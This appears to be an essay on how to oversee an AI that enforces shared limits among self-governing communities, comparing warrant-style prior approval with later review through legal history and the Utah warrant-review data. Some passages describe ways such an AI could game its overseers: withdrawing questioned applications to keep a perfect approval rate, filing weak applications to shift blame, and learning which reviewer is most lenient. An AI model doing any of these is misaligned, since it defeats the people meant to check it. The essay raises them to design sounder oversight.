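# Prior Authorization or Later Review: Checking an AI That Enforces Limits Among Self-Governing Communities

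## An AI that enforces shared limits among self-governing communities

A pluralist framework is a political order in which many communities live by their own rules, within a few limits that bind all of them. One community might own everything in common while its neighbour organises public life around a single religion. The limits usually include bans on attacking other communities and on holding members against their will.

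Somebody has to uphold those limits, and a few writers on advanced AI have considered giving an AI system both the task and the power to do so. Such an AI enforcer would sometimes have to act inside a community that doesn't want it there, which raises the question of who checks it, and when. It might need approval from an independent body before it intervenes, or it might act on its own judgment and answer for the results afterwards.

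No AI currently enforces shared limits among self-governing communities, so the evidence on how to check one is by analogy. Most of it comes from institutions in which humans check other humans, such as the courts that issue search warrants. A smaller part comes from people who approve or audit the actions of today's AI systems. These analogies can show how a type of check tends to fail, but not how often it would fail when applied to a very capable AI.

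### Where the idea comes from

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the pluralist framework its best-known modern form. In "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes utopia as a framework within which people try out very different kinds of communities. The framework is libertarian, but the communities need not be, and Nozick thought that perhaps none of them would choose to be. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives examples that include a kibbutz and a community that puts one form of worship at the centre of its public life. A minimal state maintains the framework by protecting people against force, theft and fraud, and does little else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society should coercively demand only what he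 called the ethics of respect, a set of negative rights (rights not to have certain things done to you).

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wanted even less central authority. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) made freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society, which he described as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy above them. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that society is the sea and the associations are the islands. Each association sets its own rules and may enforce them on its members, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion.

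So it matters a great deal that people can leave, and someone may have to make sure that they can. Kukathas doubts that Nozick's minimal state is the right body to do this. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* summarises his reasons, which are that taxes to fund the state might put an end to communities that produce little surplus, and that a state securing the right of exit has to make its own decisions about that right.

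Kukathas (2001), in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, examined what happens when a community won't let people leave. He imagined two societies that share one principle, that nobody may use force first against another's person or property.

In the first society, the Federation of Liberty, the principle stops outsiders from forcing their way into a community that hasn't attacked them. Some people there may live in inherited debt bondage or slavery. A captive may appoint an agent to rescue her. But a captive who can't get word out can't appoint one, and would-be rescuers have no right to inspect the community's premises or records to find out whether she wants one.

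The other society, the Union of Liberty, applies the principle to every individual everywhere. Members may give up particular liberties if they do so explicitly, and outsiders may intervene where a community has taken liberties away without consent. Someone must decide when that has happened, so Kukathas concludes that the Union needs a central judicial body with final authority over when intervention is lawful and who may carry it out. He thinks the most powerful groups would probably take control of that body. He finds neither society especially hospitable to liberty. The two societies are a warning for an AI enforcer, because a rule strict enough to prevent wrongful raids can also prevent anyone from finding people held captive.

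In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander turned the same image into a thought experiment. A wizard hands out maps of a new archipelago, and groups of like-minded people sail off to found colonies under their own charters. A thin common government, UniGov, stops wars between the colonies, stops pollution that would destroy a neighbour, and keeps unwanted media out of communities that have opted out of them. Its most important job is to help children who grow up and find that they don't belong. Anyone may go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and if a community uses the slightest coercion to keep someone in, UniGov burns the city and salts the field. Every child also takes a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to reach them.

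That is deliberate exaggeration, but the account does go from offence to punishment without anyone establishing the facts. Alexander's scheme does better than Kukathas's Federation on information. Its embassies and compulsory classes put an outside official within reach of every member, so the captive has somebody to tell. However, every community has to accept a permanent outside presence.

### Putting an AI in that position

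Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a machine for this role thirteen years before Alexander's essay. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls the proposal the Sysop Scenario, after the "system operator" of a computer system. In this scenario, one superintelligent AI serves as the operating system of the whole solar system, and any separate communities run on top of it.

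Yudkowsky reached this idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in many separate "polises". He saw two problems with leaving such polises to themselves. If each new superintelligence founds a polis with its own values, most may be benign, but eventually an aggressor will appear and take over every polis that lacks an impregnable defence. If instead every polis has perfect defences, the rulers of one could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop them. He called this second problem the "hell polis" problem.

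The Sysop addresses both, because it operates beneath every community. Yudkowsky hoped it would be utterly unobtrusive. A person could do anything with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error.

In Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario, the enforcer itself blocks violations as they are attempted, and he describes no outside body that approves or reviews the block. This did not trouble him much because he thought humans fear power only because evolution gave them a tendency to abuse it, which an AI needn't share. He said explicitly that his verdict depends on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power. Even if that claim is true, it addresses only abuse, and an incorruptible system can still misread what is happening inside a closed community. Yudkowsky also noted that the scenario was his personal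 opinion and that its merit depended on its predicted consequences. If no single entity could be trusted with power, he wrote, then friendliness itself would require many independent civilisations. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) updated the part of his theory about what a friendly AI should aim at, so the Sysop is now mainly of historical interest.

A tighter specification came a quarter of a century later from Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defined "bounded superintelligent authority" in order to test the concept, without recommending it. An arrangement qualifies only if it meets all five of these conditions:

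1. An AI system whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution, across a broad range of areas relevant to government, holds a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
2. A constitution confines the system's authority to a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that they haven't explicitly delegated.
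4. The constitution gives human institutions the means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The arrangement must go through reauthorization at regular intervals.

The conditions rule out a world government, and democratic self-government continues at the lower levels. Rost also assumes a single system that at least tries to fulfil its mandate. An enforcer for a pluralist framework fits the definition fairly well, and its domain would be the shared limits.

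But none of the five conditions covers individual interventions. Human institutions can narrow or end the AI's role, and they periodically decide whether to renew it. Between renewals, a system could meet every condition and still search any community within its domain without asking permission. Rost's definition leaves open whether it should have to ask.

Rost's own analysis suggests the choice matters. He tests the arrangement on six dimensions and finds structural failures on four, including scope, where the limits on the mandate erode. In a crisis, people press the system to act beyond its mandate, and when the action works, its success makes approval after the fact likely. Rost regards this as a hard but familiar design problem that mandate limits enforced by independent review could address. He is more pessimistic about domination, the worry that a power people can't effectively contest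 is objectionable even when it behaves well. In *Superintelligence and Law*, a work of legal scholarship, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take on roles that include enforcing law. In Kolt's view, their superhuman capacity for information and enforcement would both bolster and undermine institutions that rest on the rule of law.

The opposing view favors many local AI stewards over a single AI "gardener" that tends humanity from above. One AI might look after a river and another a city, and none would have a mandate beyond its own place. Designers would cap each steward's resources, set an expiry date and build in pacts against expansion. Any change of scope would need new democratic authorization. There would then be no permanent top authority for anyone to seize.

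Critics reply that one AI without such caps would have a huge advantage over all the AIs that accept them, as in Yudkowsky's deck of cards example. Advocates answer that technology should be shaped so that defence beats attack and modest, cooperative systems can hold their own. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the aggressor, but it makes the problem of the hell polis worse, since strong defences also protect the torturer. And if a community's own AI has persuaded its members to accept atrocities, somebody must still decide whether the neighbours may enter, cut off supplies, or only send messages across the border. With local stewards, several enforcers would face this problem instead of one, and each could be wrong about a neighbour.

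### A settlement that may be holding its members

In an invented case, a closed settlement of 2,000 people belongs to a pluralist framework, and one of the shared limits is that every member may leave. About thirty people used to leave each year, but nobody has left in the last eighteen months. Satellite images show a new fence and, on two nights, a truck turning back at the gate. The enforcer has also received one message, apparently from a woman inside, who writes that the elders have taken her identity papers. The elders say that the members vowed to stay together through some hard years, and that the fence is for livestock.

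Either story could be true, and the message could be a forgery by someone with a grudge. The individual's right to leave and the group's right to run its own affairs are both at stake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats them separately. The meaning of "may leave" is also open to dispute. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, argue against Kukathas that a right to leave without coercion is insufficient, because people also need the capabilities to use it. On that reading, an unlocked gate doesn't settle whether the woman may leave if she has no papers and has never heard of anywhere else to go.

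The enforcer could do four kinds of thing, which intrude more and more deeply.

The enforcer could watch from outside by studying images, counting vehicles on the public road, and talking to people who left years ago. Strictly speaking, this is not an intervention, which means any act by the enforcer inside a community without that community's consent. The distinction is less clear than it seems, because a very capable system might work out from electricity use and purchases who sleeps in which building, and so learn much of what it would have learned from a search.

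The AI could search the settlement by sending investigators through the gate, reading its messages, or questioning members in private. Most of the 2,000 members are under no suspicion, and a search would expose them too.

It could restrain people or equipment. It might hold the gate open by force, disable vehicles or detain the guards.

Finally, it could impose a penalty, such as a fine, a trade embargo, or prison for the elders.

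How deeply an act intrudes is different from how hard it is to reverse. Most people would call searching 2,000 people's letters milder than imposing a fine, but the enforcer can refund a fine with interest, and it can't restore those people's privacy once it has read their letters.

Two errors are possible throughout. Wrongful intervention means acting against a community that has broken no shared limit, or going further than the breach justifies. Wrongful inaction means leaving a real breach alone, or reaching it too late. Suppose the enforcer puts the probability that the settlement is holding people at *p*. Write *W* for the harm of intervening wrongly and *N* for the harm of wrongly doing nothing. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and waiting has an expected harm of *p* × *N*, so acting is better when

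*p* > *W* / (*W* + *N*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *N* is 4. If a needless search does harm of 1, the enforcer should search once *p* exceeds 20%. If needlessly detaining the elders does harm of 16, it should detain them only if *p* exceeds 80%. Evidence that puts *p* at 50% would therefore justify the search but not the arrests.

The arithmetic is simple, but people would dispute the estimate of *p* and the numbers put on the two harms. Without an outside check, the enforcer chooses all of them. Wrongful raids are also easier to notice than wrongful inaction. A wrongful raid leaves up to 2,000 witnesses with a grievance, whereas the victims of wrongful inaction are the people who can't get word out. A record that consists of complaints will therefore make an enforcer look too aggressive even when its worse failing is neglect.

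### Checking before and checking after

Prior authorization, or *ex ante* control, means that an independent body must approve an intervention before the enforcer acts. The most familiar form is the warrant, in which a judge approves one described intervention in writing, based on sworn evidence. Later review, or *ex post* control, means that an independent body examines the act afterward and can undo it, compensate people for it or sanction whoever is responsible. A framework can require both for the same act.

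In the settlement, prior authorization could stop a baseless search before anyone goes through the gate. But it takes time, and a reviewer who wrongly refuses prevents a justified rescue. A body that only hears requests also never learns of the settlements that the enforcer chose to ignore. Later review can reach those cases if somebody outside knows enough to bring one. It also lets the enforcer act tonight if the message is genuine. If the message is forged, however, the reviewers learn of the mistake only after the 2,000 people have lived through the search.

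Either check does little good unless the body that carries it out is independent, and a separate name and budget are not enough. The enforcer must have no say in who sits on the body, what they earn or whether they keep their posts. Given Kukathas's worry about capture, the strongest communities must have no say in these matters either.

The body's answer also has to be binding. Rost gives the example of the European Union's "yellow card", with which national parliaments can object that a draft law belongs at the national level. Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 against a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of support in the Council, and the rules would have allowed it to go ahead despite the objections.

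Rost puts most weight on reviewers' ability to judge the case. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because their own staff economists can tell whether it is hitting its inflation target. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 on COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, it could not compel the developer to disclose how the program worked, and settled for requiring warnings to judges. Reviewers who can't follow an AI enforcer's reasoning would be worse off than that court. Rost argues that openness, the duty to justify decisions and the threat of sanctions would then all weaken, because they depend on overseers who can evaluate performance for themselves.

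If the reviewers in the settlement case see only the enforcer's summary and its own estimate of *p*, they can't check the evidence behind them. They need the original images, a way to test whether the message is genuine, and their own people to find and question the members who left before the fence went up.

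## How a search warrant works, step by step

Lawyers have argued over the search warrant more than any other form of prior authorization. In the United States, it rests on the Fourth Amendment, a single sentence ratified in 1791 that protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. The amendment allows a warrant only with probable cause, a sworn statement, and a particular description of the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Courts have built a procedure on those conditions, and an AI enforcer seeking to search the closed settlement would have to supply something at each stage.

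### From the sworn application to the return

An officer who wants a warrant first writes an affidavit, a statement under oath of the facts that justify the search. Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012), in *Taking Warrants Seriously*, point out that these facts must be specific to the case, so an officer can't simply write that the suspect may have drugs. "The elders are holding people captive" would fail for the same reason. The enforcer would have to hand over the dated satellite images, the number of people who left in each earlier year, and the woman's full message, with an account of how it arrived. It should also include the elders' explanation about the livestock, because the magistrate, the official who decides, normally hears only from the applicant (lawyers call this deciding *ex parte*).

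Lying under this oath is a crime, which deters some officers but not others. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) recounts that investigators later found officers had perjured themselves to get the warrant for the 2020 raid in which Louisville police killed Breonna Taylor in her home. An officer willing to lie can easily describe facts that amount to probable cause, and according to Dorf on Law's *The Warrant Requirement* (2018), he will probably invent more than he needs. An AI enforcer can't go to prison for perjury, so some person or organisation would have to swear to its evidence and answer for it.

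The magistrate then decides whether the facts amount to probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and had confirmed some of its predictions about the couple's travel. The Supreme Court upheld the warrant. It told magistrates to weigh all the circumstances together and ask whether there was a fair probability that the search would turn up evidence of a crime. Like that letter, the woman's message comes from someone nobody can vouch for, but the enforcer can check details that an outsider would be unlikely to know. If the message mentions the two nights on which a truck turned back at the gate, and nobody has published the satellite images, it is much less likely that an outsider forged it.

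The Court has never put a number on "fair probability", and Kerr argues in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* that it shouldn't. The law professor Cynthia Lee, in an abstract in the American Judges Association's *Thinking About Probable Cause* (2019), criticizes the Court for giving very little guidance on how much certainty an officer needs, and for significantly lowering the standard in its 1983 ruling. An AI enforcer could attach a probability to every application, which would make it harder to avoid the question of how high the probability must be. With the illustrative harms used earlier for the settlement, a search was worthwhile above 20% and an arrest only above 80%. American law requires probable cause for both, but a framework could set a different threshold for each type of intervention.

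An independent person must also sign the warrant. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must draw the inferences from the evidence, because the officer is "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". According to the legal reference site FindLaw, such cases require whoever issues a warrant to be neutral and detached, and to be capable of judging whether probable cause exists.

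The Supreme Court has rejected warrants in two cases because the person issuing them was not neutral. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the state's attorney general had signed the warrant while leading the murder investigation. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the magistrate earned a fee for each warrant he issued and nothing for a refusal. Magistrates can also lack competence. In *State v. Hoffman*, a 2014 Ohio case, a magistrate who had issued arrest warrants for 17 years testified that she did not know what probable cause was. Orin Kerr noted in *Magistrate issues arrest warrants for 17 years but is new to "probable cause"* that officers would just say the suspect had committed an offence, and the magistrates would issue the warrant without hearing why the officers thought so.

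Those tests require less independence than the enforcer's reviewers would need. FindLaw notes that the Court has not required magistrates to have the secure tenure and guaranteed salary of federal judges. Police can also often choose their magistrate. Bar-Gill and Friedman see no reason to tolerate this and want random assignment, so that an officer never knows whether the magistrate will be strict or lenient. An AI enforcer that filed hundreds of applications would soon learn which reviewer was most lenient, so the body that rules on the settlement would also need to assign cases at random.

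If the magistrate agrees, the warrant must specifically describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. FindLaw's *The Need for a Warrant to Conduct a Search or Seizure* explains that this rule is meant to make general searches impossible and to leave the officer no discretion over what to take. In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), an agent listed in his application the weapons he was looking for but left them off the warrant. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid even though a magistrate had signed it.

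A warrant to search the settlement for "evidence of captivity" would be just as bad. The enforcer might instead ask to search the elders' office for the identity papers and the gatehouse for its log, and to interview each adult privately about whether they want to leave. Interviewing every adult stretches the idea of particularity, but the enforcer may not know who wrote the message. It would have a much weaker case for reading all 2,000 people's letters, since it has no evidence pointing to any particular letter.

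The same limits govern the search itself. Officers may look only where the things they are searching for could be, so they may open a desk drawer to look for identity papers but not to look for a captive person. The enforcer would have to supply a record of where its investigators went and everything its systems read, because an AI could go through a whole archive in the time an investigator takes to open one file, without anyone in the room noticing.

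Afterwards the officers return the warrant to the court with an inventory of what they took. Dorf on Law suggests that officers who tell the truth will probably find evidence more often than liars do, so a magistrate who checks the inventories might notice an officer who keeps applying for warrants and finding nothing. Reviewers could do this more exactly if an enforcer put a probability in each application. Suppose it had estimated *p* at about 50% in forty applications and found captives in three. Accurate estimates would have led to captives in about twenty. Unless the captors were very good at hiding people, the estimates were much too high, and the reviewers should discount the next one. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, defends this sort of inference in general, arguing that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions. The return from the settlement would therefore have to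 include the number of people who asked to leave, even if that number was zero.

A magistrate's decision to issue a warrant is hard to overturn. According to FindLaw, reviewing courts uphold it if the magistrate had a substantial basis for it, and they accept weaker evidence than they would if the officer had acted without a warrant. This encourages officers to seek a warrant first, but it also means that the magistrate's few minutes with the affidavit may be the only time anyone examines it closely.

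### Why the check comes before the search

In most areas the law lets people act and holds them liable afterward if they acted wrongly. In *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991), William Stuntz asked why searches should be different. Bar-Gill and Friedman, who build on Stuntz, mention two advantages of later review. It saves litigation costs, and it deals with what happened instead of what might happen.

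One of Stuntz's answers is that a warrant application commits the officer to a story before anyone knows what the search will find. An officer who has already found drugs in a car can remember a smell or a nervous glance that would have justified the search. Before the search, he doesn't know which memory he will need. The problem would be worse for an enforcer that watches thousands of data streams, because it could nearly always find something in them that pointed to whatever its search turned up. If investigators searched the settlement for captives and found a store of illegal weapons, some purchase record from last spring would then look suspicious.

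An enforcer can commit to its reasons before acting without getting anyone's permission, though. Where warrants are too slow or burdensome, Bar-Gill and Friedman think police might get similar benefits by recording in advance what they are doing and why. An AI enforcer could do this easily by filing its reasons with an outside body seconds before it acted, in a register it couldn't edit. If a framework's designers wanted only this benefit, they could get it without making the woman in the settlement wait for a ruling.

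Another worry is that hindsight bias will affect the judge. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. Judges usually review a search afterwards because a defendant wants evidence excluded, so they already know that the police found some. Bar-Gill and Friedman describe a spiral in which courts strain to approve such searches by adding exceptions to the rules, and the less clear rules then make the next search easier to approve. These cases seldom involve people whom the police searched without finding anything.

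Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, tested whether knowing what a search found changes a judge's ruling. In three experiments, they gave hypothetical cases to 900 state and federal judges. Some ruled in foresight, as a judge does when deciding whether to issue a warrant. Others were told what the search had found and ruled in hindsight, as a judge does when deciding whether to admit evidence from a warrantless search. The facts that might support probable cause were the same for both groups. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups made similar rulings. Hindsight distorted the judges' sense of how likely the search had been to succeed, but it didn't affect their legal decisions.

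This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the hindsight argument, at least for professional judges who rule on a familiar legal question. However, the judges had no real defendant in front of them, and *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome did bias judges' judgments of negligence in a criminal case.

The split result matters more for an AI enforcer than for the police. American judges can rule on probable cause without stating a probability. A framework that allowed a search whenever *p* exceeded 20% would require later reviewers to estimate *p*, and hindsight distorted that kind of estimate in the experiment. Stuntz's point about the story also still holds despite the experiment, because even an unbiased judge can hear a story that somebody put together after the search.

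### The history that counts against warrants

Some scholars think that the preference for warrants gets the Fourth Amendment backwards. The best-known version of this view is Amar's *Fourth Amendment First Principles* (1994). In the eighteenth century, someone whose house was searched could sue the official for trespass, and a civil jury could hold the official liable if the search was unreasonable. A warrant protected the official from that suit, so a magistrate who had heard only one side could keep the case from a jury. On this reading, the founders feared warrants and allowed them only with probable cause, an oath and a particular description. The amendment requires all other searches only to be reasonable.

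Amar has a good deal of evidence for this. The text contains no requirement that officers get a warrant. Neither did any of the early state constitutions with similar wording, and the supreme courts of Pennsylvania, New Hampshire and Massachusetts dismissed claims that one was implied. In 1792, a year after ratification, Congress gave federal marshals the common-law power to make some arrests without a warrant. Amar would bring back the civil jury and strengthen later remedies with class actions, suits against government bodies, court orders and administrative compensation. He presents these changes as a package, and warns against weakening the exclusion of evidence while neglecting the civil remedies.

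Carol Steiker replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, in *Second Thoughts About First Principles* (1994). Bar-Gill and Friedman cite two of her arguments. She defends the preference for warrants as a "triumph of rules over standards", because an officer can tell in advance whether he has a warrant but can't so easily tell whether a jury will find that he acted reasonably. She also doubts that juries would restrain the police, because average citizens are most affected by crime and so most likely to approve of overreaching.

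Bar-Gill and Friedman call the historical theory shaky, but their main defence of warrants is practical. They argue that the later remedies Amar's package depends on have failed. Courts often give officers immunity from damages, and when a city does pay, the money comes from taxpayers who may be happy to fund aggressive policing. Where the threat of paying doesn't work, the law already requires permission first. A company needs approval before it sells a new drug, for example, because it might never be able to pay for the harm. Bar-Gill and Friedman would therefore require a warrant whenever there is time to get one, and they note that officers can now apply by telephone or video call. Courts would still punish violations afterwards, but they would mostly be enforcing a clear requirement to have a warrant.

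They expect magistrates to make better decisions than police officers because magistrates have less reason to care only about catching criminals. They also expect that an officer who must write down his reasons will stop and think, and may drop the idea. To show how uncertainty helps, they score applications from zero to ten and suppose that the unknown magistrate's threshold lies somewhere between two and eight. The officer won't bother with anything below two, and if applying takes effort or a refusal hurts him, he will aim well above two. But if applying is too burdensome, he will also give up searches that were justified.

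Psychological experiments suggest that people who must justify a decision to somebody else tend to make it more carefully. In Pittsburgh, a court-supervised agreement forced the police to report their searches under a strict scheme, and searches fell fairly dramatically while crime rates seemed not to change in any meaningful way. But the agreement required reports, not a magistrate's approval, so the case supports the value of giving reasons much better than the value of asking permission. We don't know whether an AI would reconsider a search because it had to write down its reasons, and the psychological experiments can't settle it because they used people.

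A new pluralist framework needn't resolve what Americans believed in 1791, but it could still recreate the arrangement Amar describes, in which one body's approval shields the enforcer from everyone else. If the reviewers approve a search of the settlement and it turns out that nobody was a captive, the 2,000 members should still be able to claim compensation, and an approval obtained with bad evidence should protect nobody. Steiker's doubt about juries also applies here, because jurors from neighbouring communities may dislike or fear the settlement and so be inclined to find almost any search reasonable.

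Prior approval can shift blame in another way. Bar-Gill and Friedman mention, but set aside, the possibility that an officer may apply for a warrant he expects the magistrate to refuse, so that the magistrate takes the blame if the suspect later commits a crime. An enforcer that wanted looser rules could do the same by submitting a series of weak applications about frightening cases.

### Warrants signed inside the agency

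In *Coolidge*, one prosecutor approved his own search. A current American dispute raises the same problem for a whole agency. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can arrest people for deportation on administrative warrants, which immigration officials sign and no judge reviews. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rules ICE's Warrantless Home Entries Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that for decades, legal aid groups and local governments told residents that ICE could not enter a home without consent or a judge's warrant.

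In May 2025 Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, signed a memo that allowed agents to enter homes based only on Form I-205, an administrative warrant. Lyons acknowledged that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had not historically relied on such warrants alone to arrest people in their homes. But the department's lawyers had recently concluded that neither the Constitution nor immigration law prohibited doing so. The public learned of the memo from a whistleblower in January 2026. Gill (2026), in *DHS Refuses to Release Email Justifying Warrantless Entry by ICE*, describes suing for the lawyers' reasoning, which was in an email that the department would release only with redactions.

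The policy lets agents enter only to arrest somebody who already has a deportation order, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The memo requires that order to be final, and it comes from an immigration judge, an immigration appeals board or a federal judge, as El Comercio's *¿Puede ICE entrar a tu casa sin una orden* explains. So somebody outside ICE has reviewed the case and decided that this person must leave the country. But only ICE, the agency that wants to enter, has signed off on whether he lives at the address, who else is asleep there and whether agents have good reason to break down the door. Similarly, if an independent body had ruled two years ago that the settlement's elders must let members leave, that ruling wouldn't establish whether there was good reason to search the settlement tonight.

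Davis Vanguard reported in January 2026 that a judge had ruled ICE's home entries without judicial warrants unconstitutional, but the department kept the memo. On 30 January, two immigrant groups in Boston filed a lawsuit, and a third group later joined them. In *Lawsuit challenges ICE ability to enter homes without warrants from US judges*, Raymond (2026) called it the first case to challenge the policy itself. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Halting ICE’s Home Invasion Policy*, one of the three groups objected that ICE was relying on "paperwork it created itself". Immigrants and US citizens filed a second suit in Washington, D.C., in April (ACLU of DC, *Immigrants and U.S. Citizens Sue DHS over Unconstitutional “Home Entry” Policy*, 2026).

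The department suspended the practice after its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, indicated in March that he was reviewing its legality. La Opinión's *ICE podría entrar en casas sin orden judicial* (2026) reported that as of early December 2026 the review was still going on and nobody had withdrawn the memo. At a hearing in Boston, the plaintiffs asked Judge Julia Kobick to declare the policy unlawful so that ICE couldn't revive it. She was uneasy that an agent might decide to enter a home on an administrative warrant alone. She had not yet ruled, and she also questioned whether the groups had standing, the legal right to bring the case. Law360's *DHS Says Warrantless Entry Challengers Lack Injury* reported that the government argues the groups have not been personally harmed.

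An AI enforcer could produce the same arrangement without a secret memo. One copy of the system could write the application and another could approve it, and the file would look complete, with sworn facts, a probability, a list of rooms and a signature. The second copy's approval would add little, because both copies would share the same training and probably the same mistakes. The Boston case also shows that a community may have trouble challenging such a practice before the enforcer has used it on them. The framework's rules would have to give someone standing to challenge it in advance, perhaps any member of any community, because the people inside a closed settlement may be the last to hear that the rules have changed.

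## What an approval rate can and cannot show

A warrant from an independent judge protects people only if the judge will refuse a bad application, and judges refuse very few applications. In Utah, police eventually get about 98% of the search warrants they ask for. A rate that high doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without a check that would catch an unfounded one. A careful judge who receives very few bad requests would have much the same rate. Critics who treat such figures as proof may still be right that rubber-stamping happens in Utah.

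### Three minutes a warrant

The Utah figure comes from de Figueiredo and colleagues, who used records from the state's electronic warrant system. An officer fills in a template, and the judge on call gets a message, opens the application and approves or denies it. The system logs, to the second, when the officer submits the application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. The researchers know of no other state that logs the opening time, which is needed to separate the time a judge spent on an application from the time it sat in a queue. Their data cover 33,465 applications from more than 3,200 officers to nearly 120 judges and magistrates between March 2017 and January 2020.

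Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less. Judges opened and approved one application in ten within sixty seconds. Denials took longer, with a median of almost seven minutes. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

The approval rate depends on what one counts. On first submission, judges approved 89.9% of applications and denied 6.2%, and officers withdrew the other 3.9%. Without the withdrawals, the first-time approval rate is over 93%. Officers can also correct a denied application and try again, and they submitted one application seventeen times. If those later approvals count too, the rate is 97% with withdrawals and 98% without them. Maximo Langer gives both sets of figures in his review of the study for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work. Leaving out withdrawals makes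 only a small difference in Utah, but it could let an AI enforcer keep a perfect approval rate by withdrawing every application that a reviewer questioned.

To find out whether the judges were reading the affidavits, the researchers compared the time each approval took with the affidavit's length. They could do this only for approved applications, because the state doesn't keep the text of the others for long. The median affidavit ran to 979 words and the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, or roughly 345 words a minute. The average adult reads nonfiction at 238 words a minute, but judges are practised readers of these documents, so the typical pace is just about believable. Many approvals were much faster. After plotting the approvals against reading speeds of up to 650 words a minute, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits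 they approved.

Judges also spent hardly any more time on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading". The link was stronger after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, districts and types of warrant, but an extra 600 words still added only about a minute, and an average adult would need two and a half minutes to read them.

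Judges who saw the early results made the fair point that much of an affidavit is filler, such as the template's standard wording and a passage on the officer's qualifications known in the trade as the "hero statement". When the researchers used a language model to pick out only the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words, which most people could read in 2 minutes 50 seconds. So the typical approval leaves enough time to read the facts once.

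The researchers examined the fastest approvals, excluding drink-driving warrants, which are short and nearly identical, and applications that a judge had already seen. Among the remaining 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, the median review lasted 43 seconds and the median statement of facts was 438 words long. A typical judge in this group would have had to read at over 600 words a minute and click the buttons as well. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

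The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says it raised problems with the method and the data almost a year before publication, and the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. According to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

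That average doesn't contradict a three-minute median. If a judge opens an application and then goes to lunch, the mean rises but the median hardly moves. The researchers' mean was about nine minutes, even after they dropped seventeen reviews that apparently lasted more than sixty hours each. Earlier data from the same system, covering nearly 9,400 approvals in the year from April 2017, show the same pattern. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, the average review took about eight minutes, but nearly 60% took less than three.

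The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess because the quoted statement doesn't identify a specific error. The researchers describe one possible fault. Some judges said the software logged them out during a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but they admit that their copy of the data probably wouldn't have shown it. Most other errors would make the times too long, since the clock keeps running while a judge takes a phone call, for example.

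De Figueiredo and colleagues count only four empirical studies of warrant applications and review in the previous forty-five years. One examined which federal judges receive wiretap requests. In a 1985 study, Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. Judges were just as quick when the officer was standing in front of them, so the electronic system can't fully explain the speed of review. A study of nearly 250 drug warrants issued in San Diego in 1998 found stock narratives instead of specific facts, and a few judges had approved the great majority of the warrants. The fourth was an investigation by The Salt Lake Tribune, which examined 844 Utah warrants from one month in 2017 and prompted the larger study.

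Within a single Utah district, some judges approve nearly everything and others less than 80%, and the slowest can take nine or ten times as long as the quickest. De Figueiredo and colleagues treat this as evidence that the average judge is not simply a rubber stamp. But several police officers told the researchers they knew which judges to avoid, and often held an application back until a friendlier judge came on shift.

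### A thousand requests

If a reviewer never refuses a sound request, the approval rate depends on what share of requests are unfounded and what share of those the reviewer catches.

| Unfounded requests | Reviewer | Refused | Approval rate | Unfounded requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Catches 80% | 40 | 96% | 10 |
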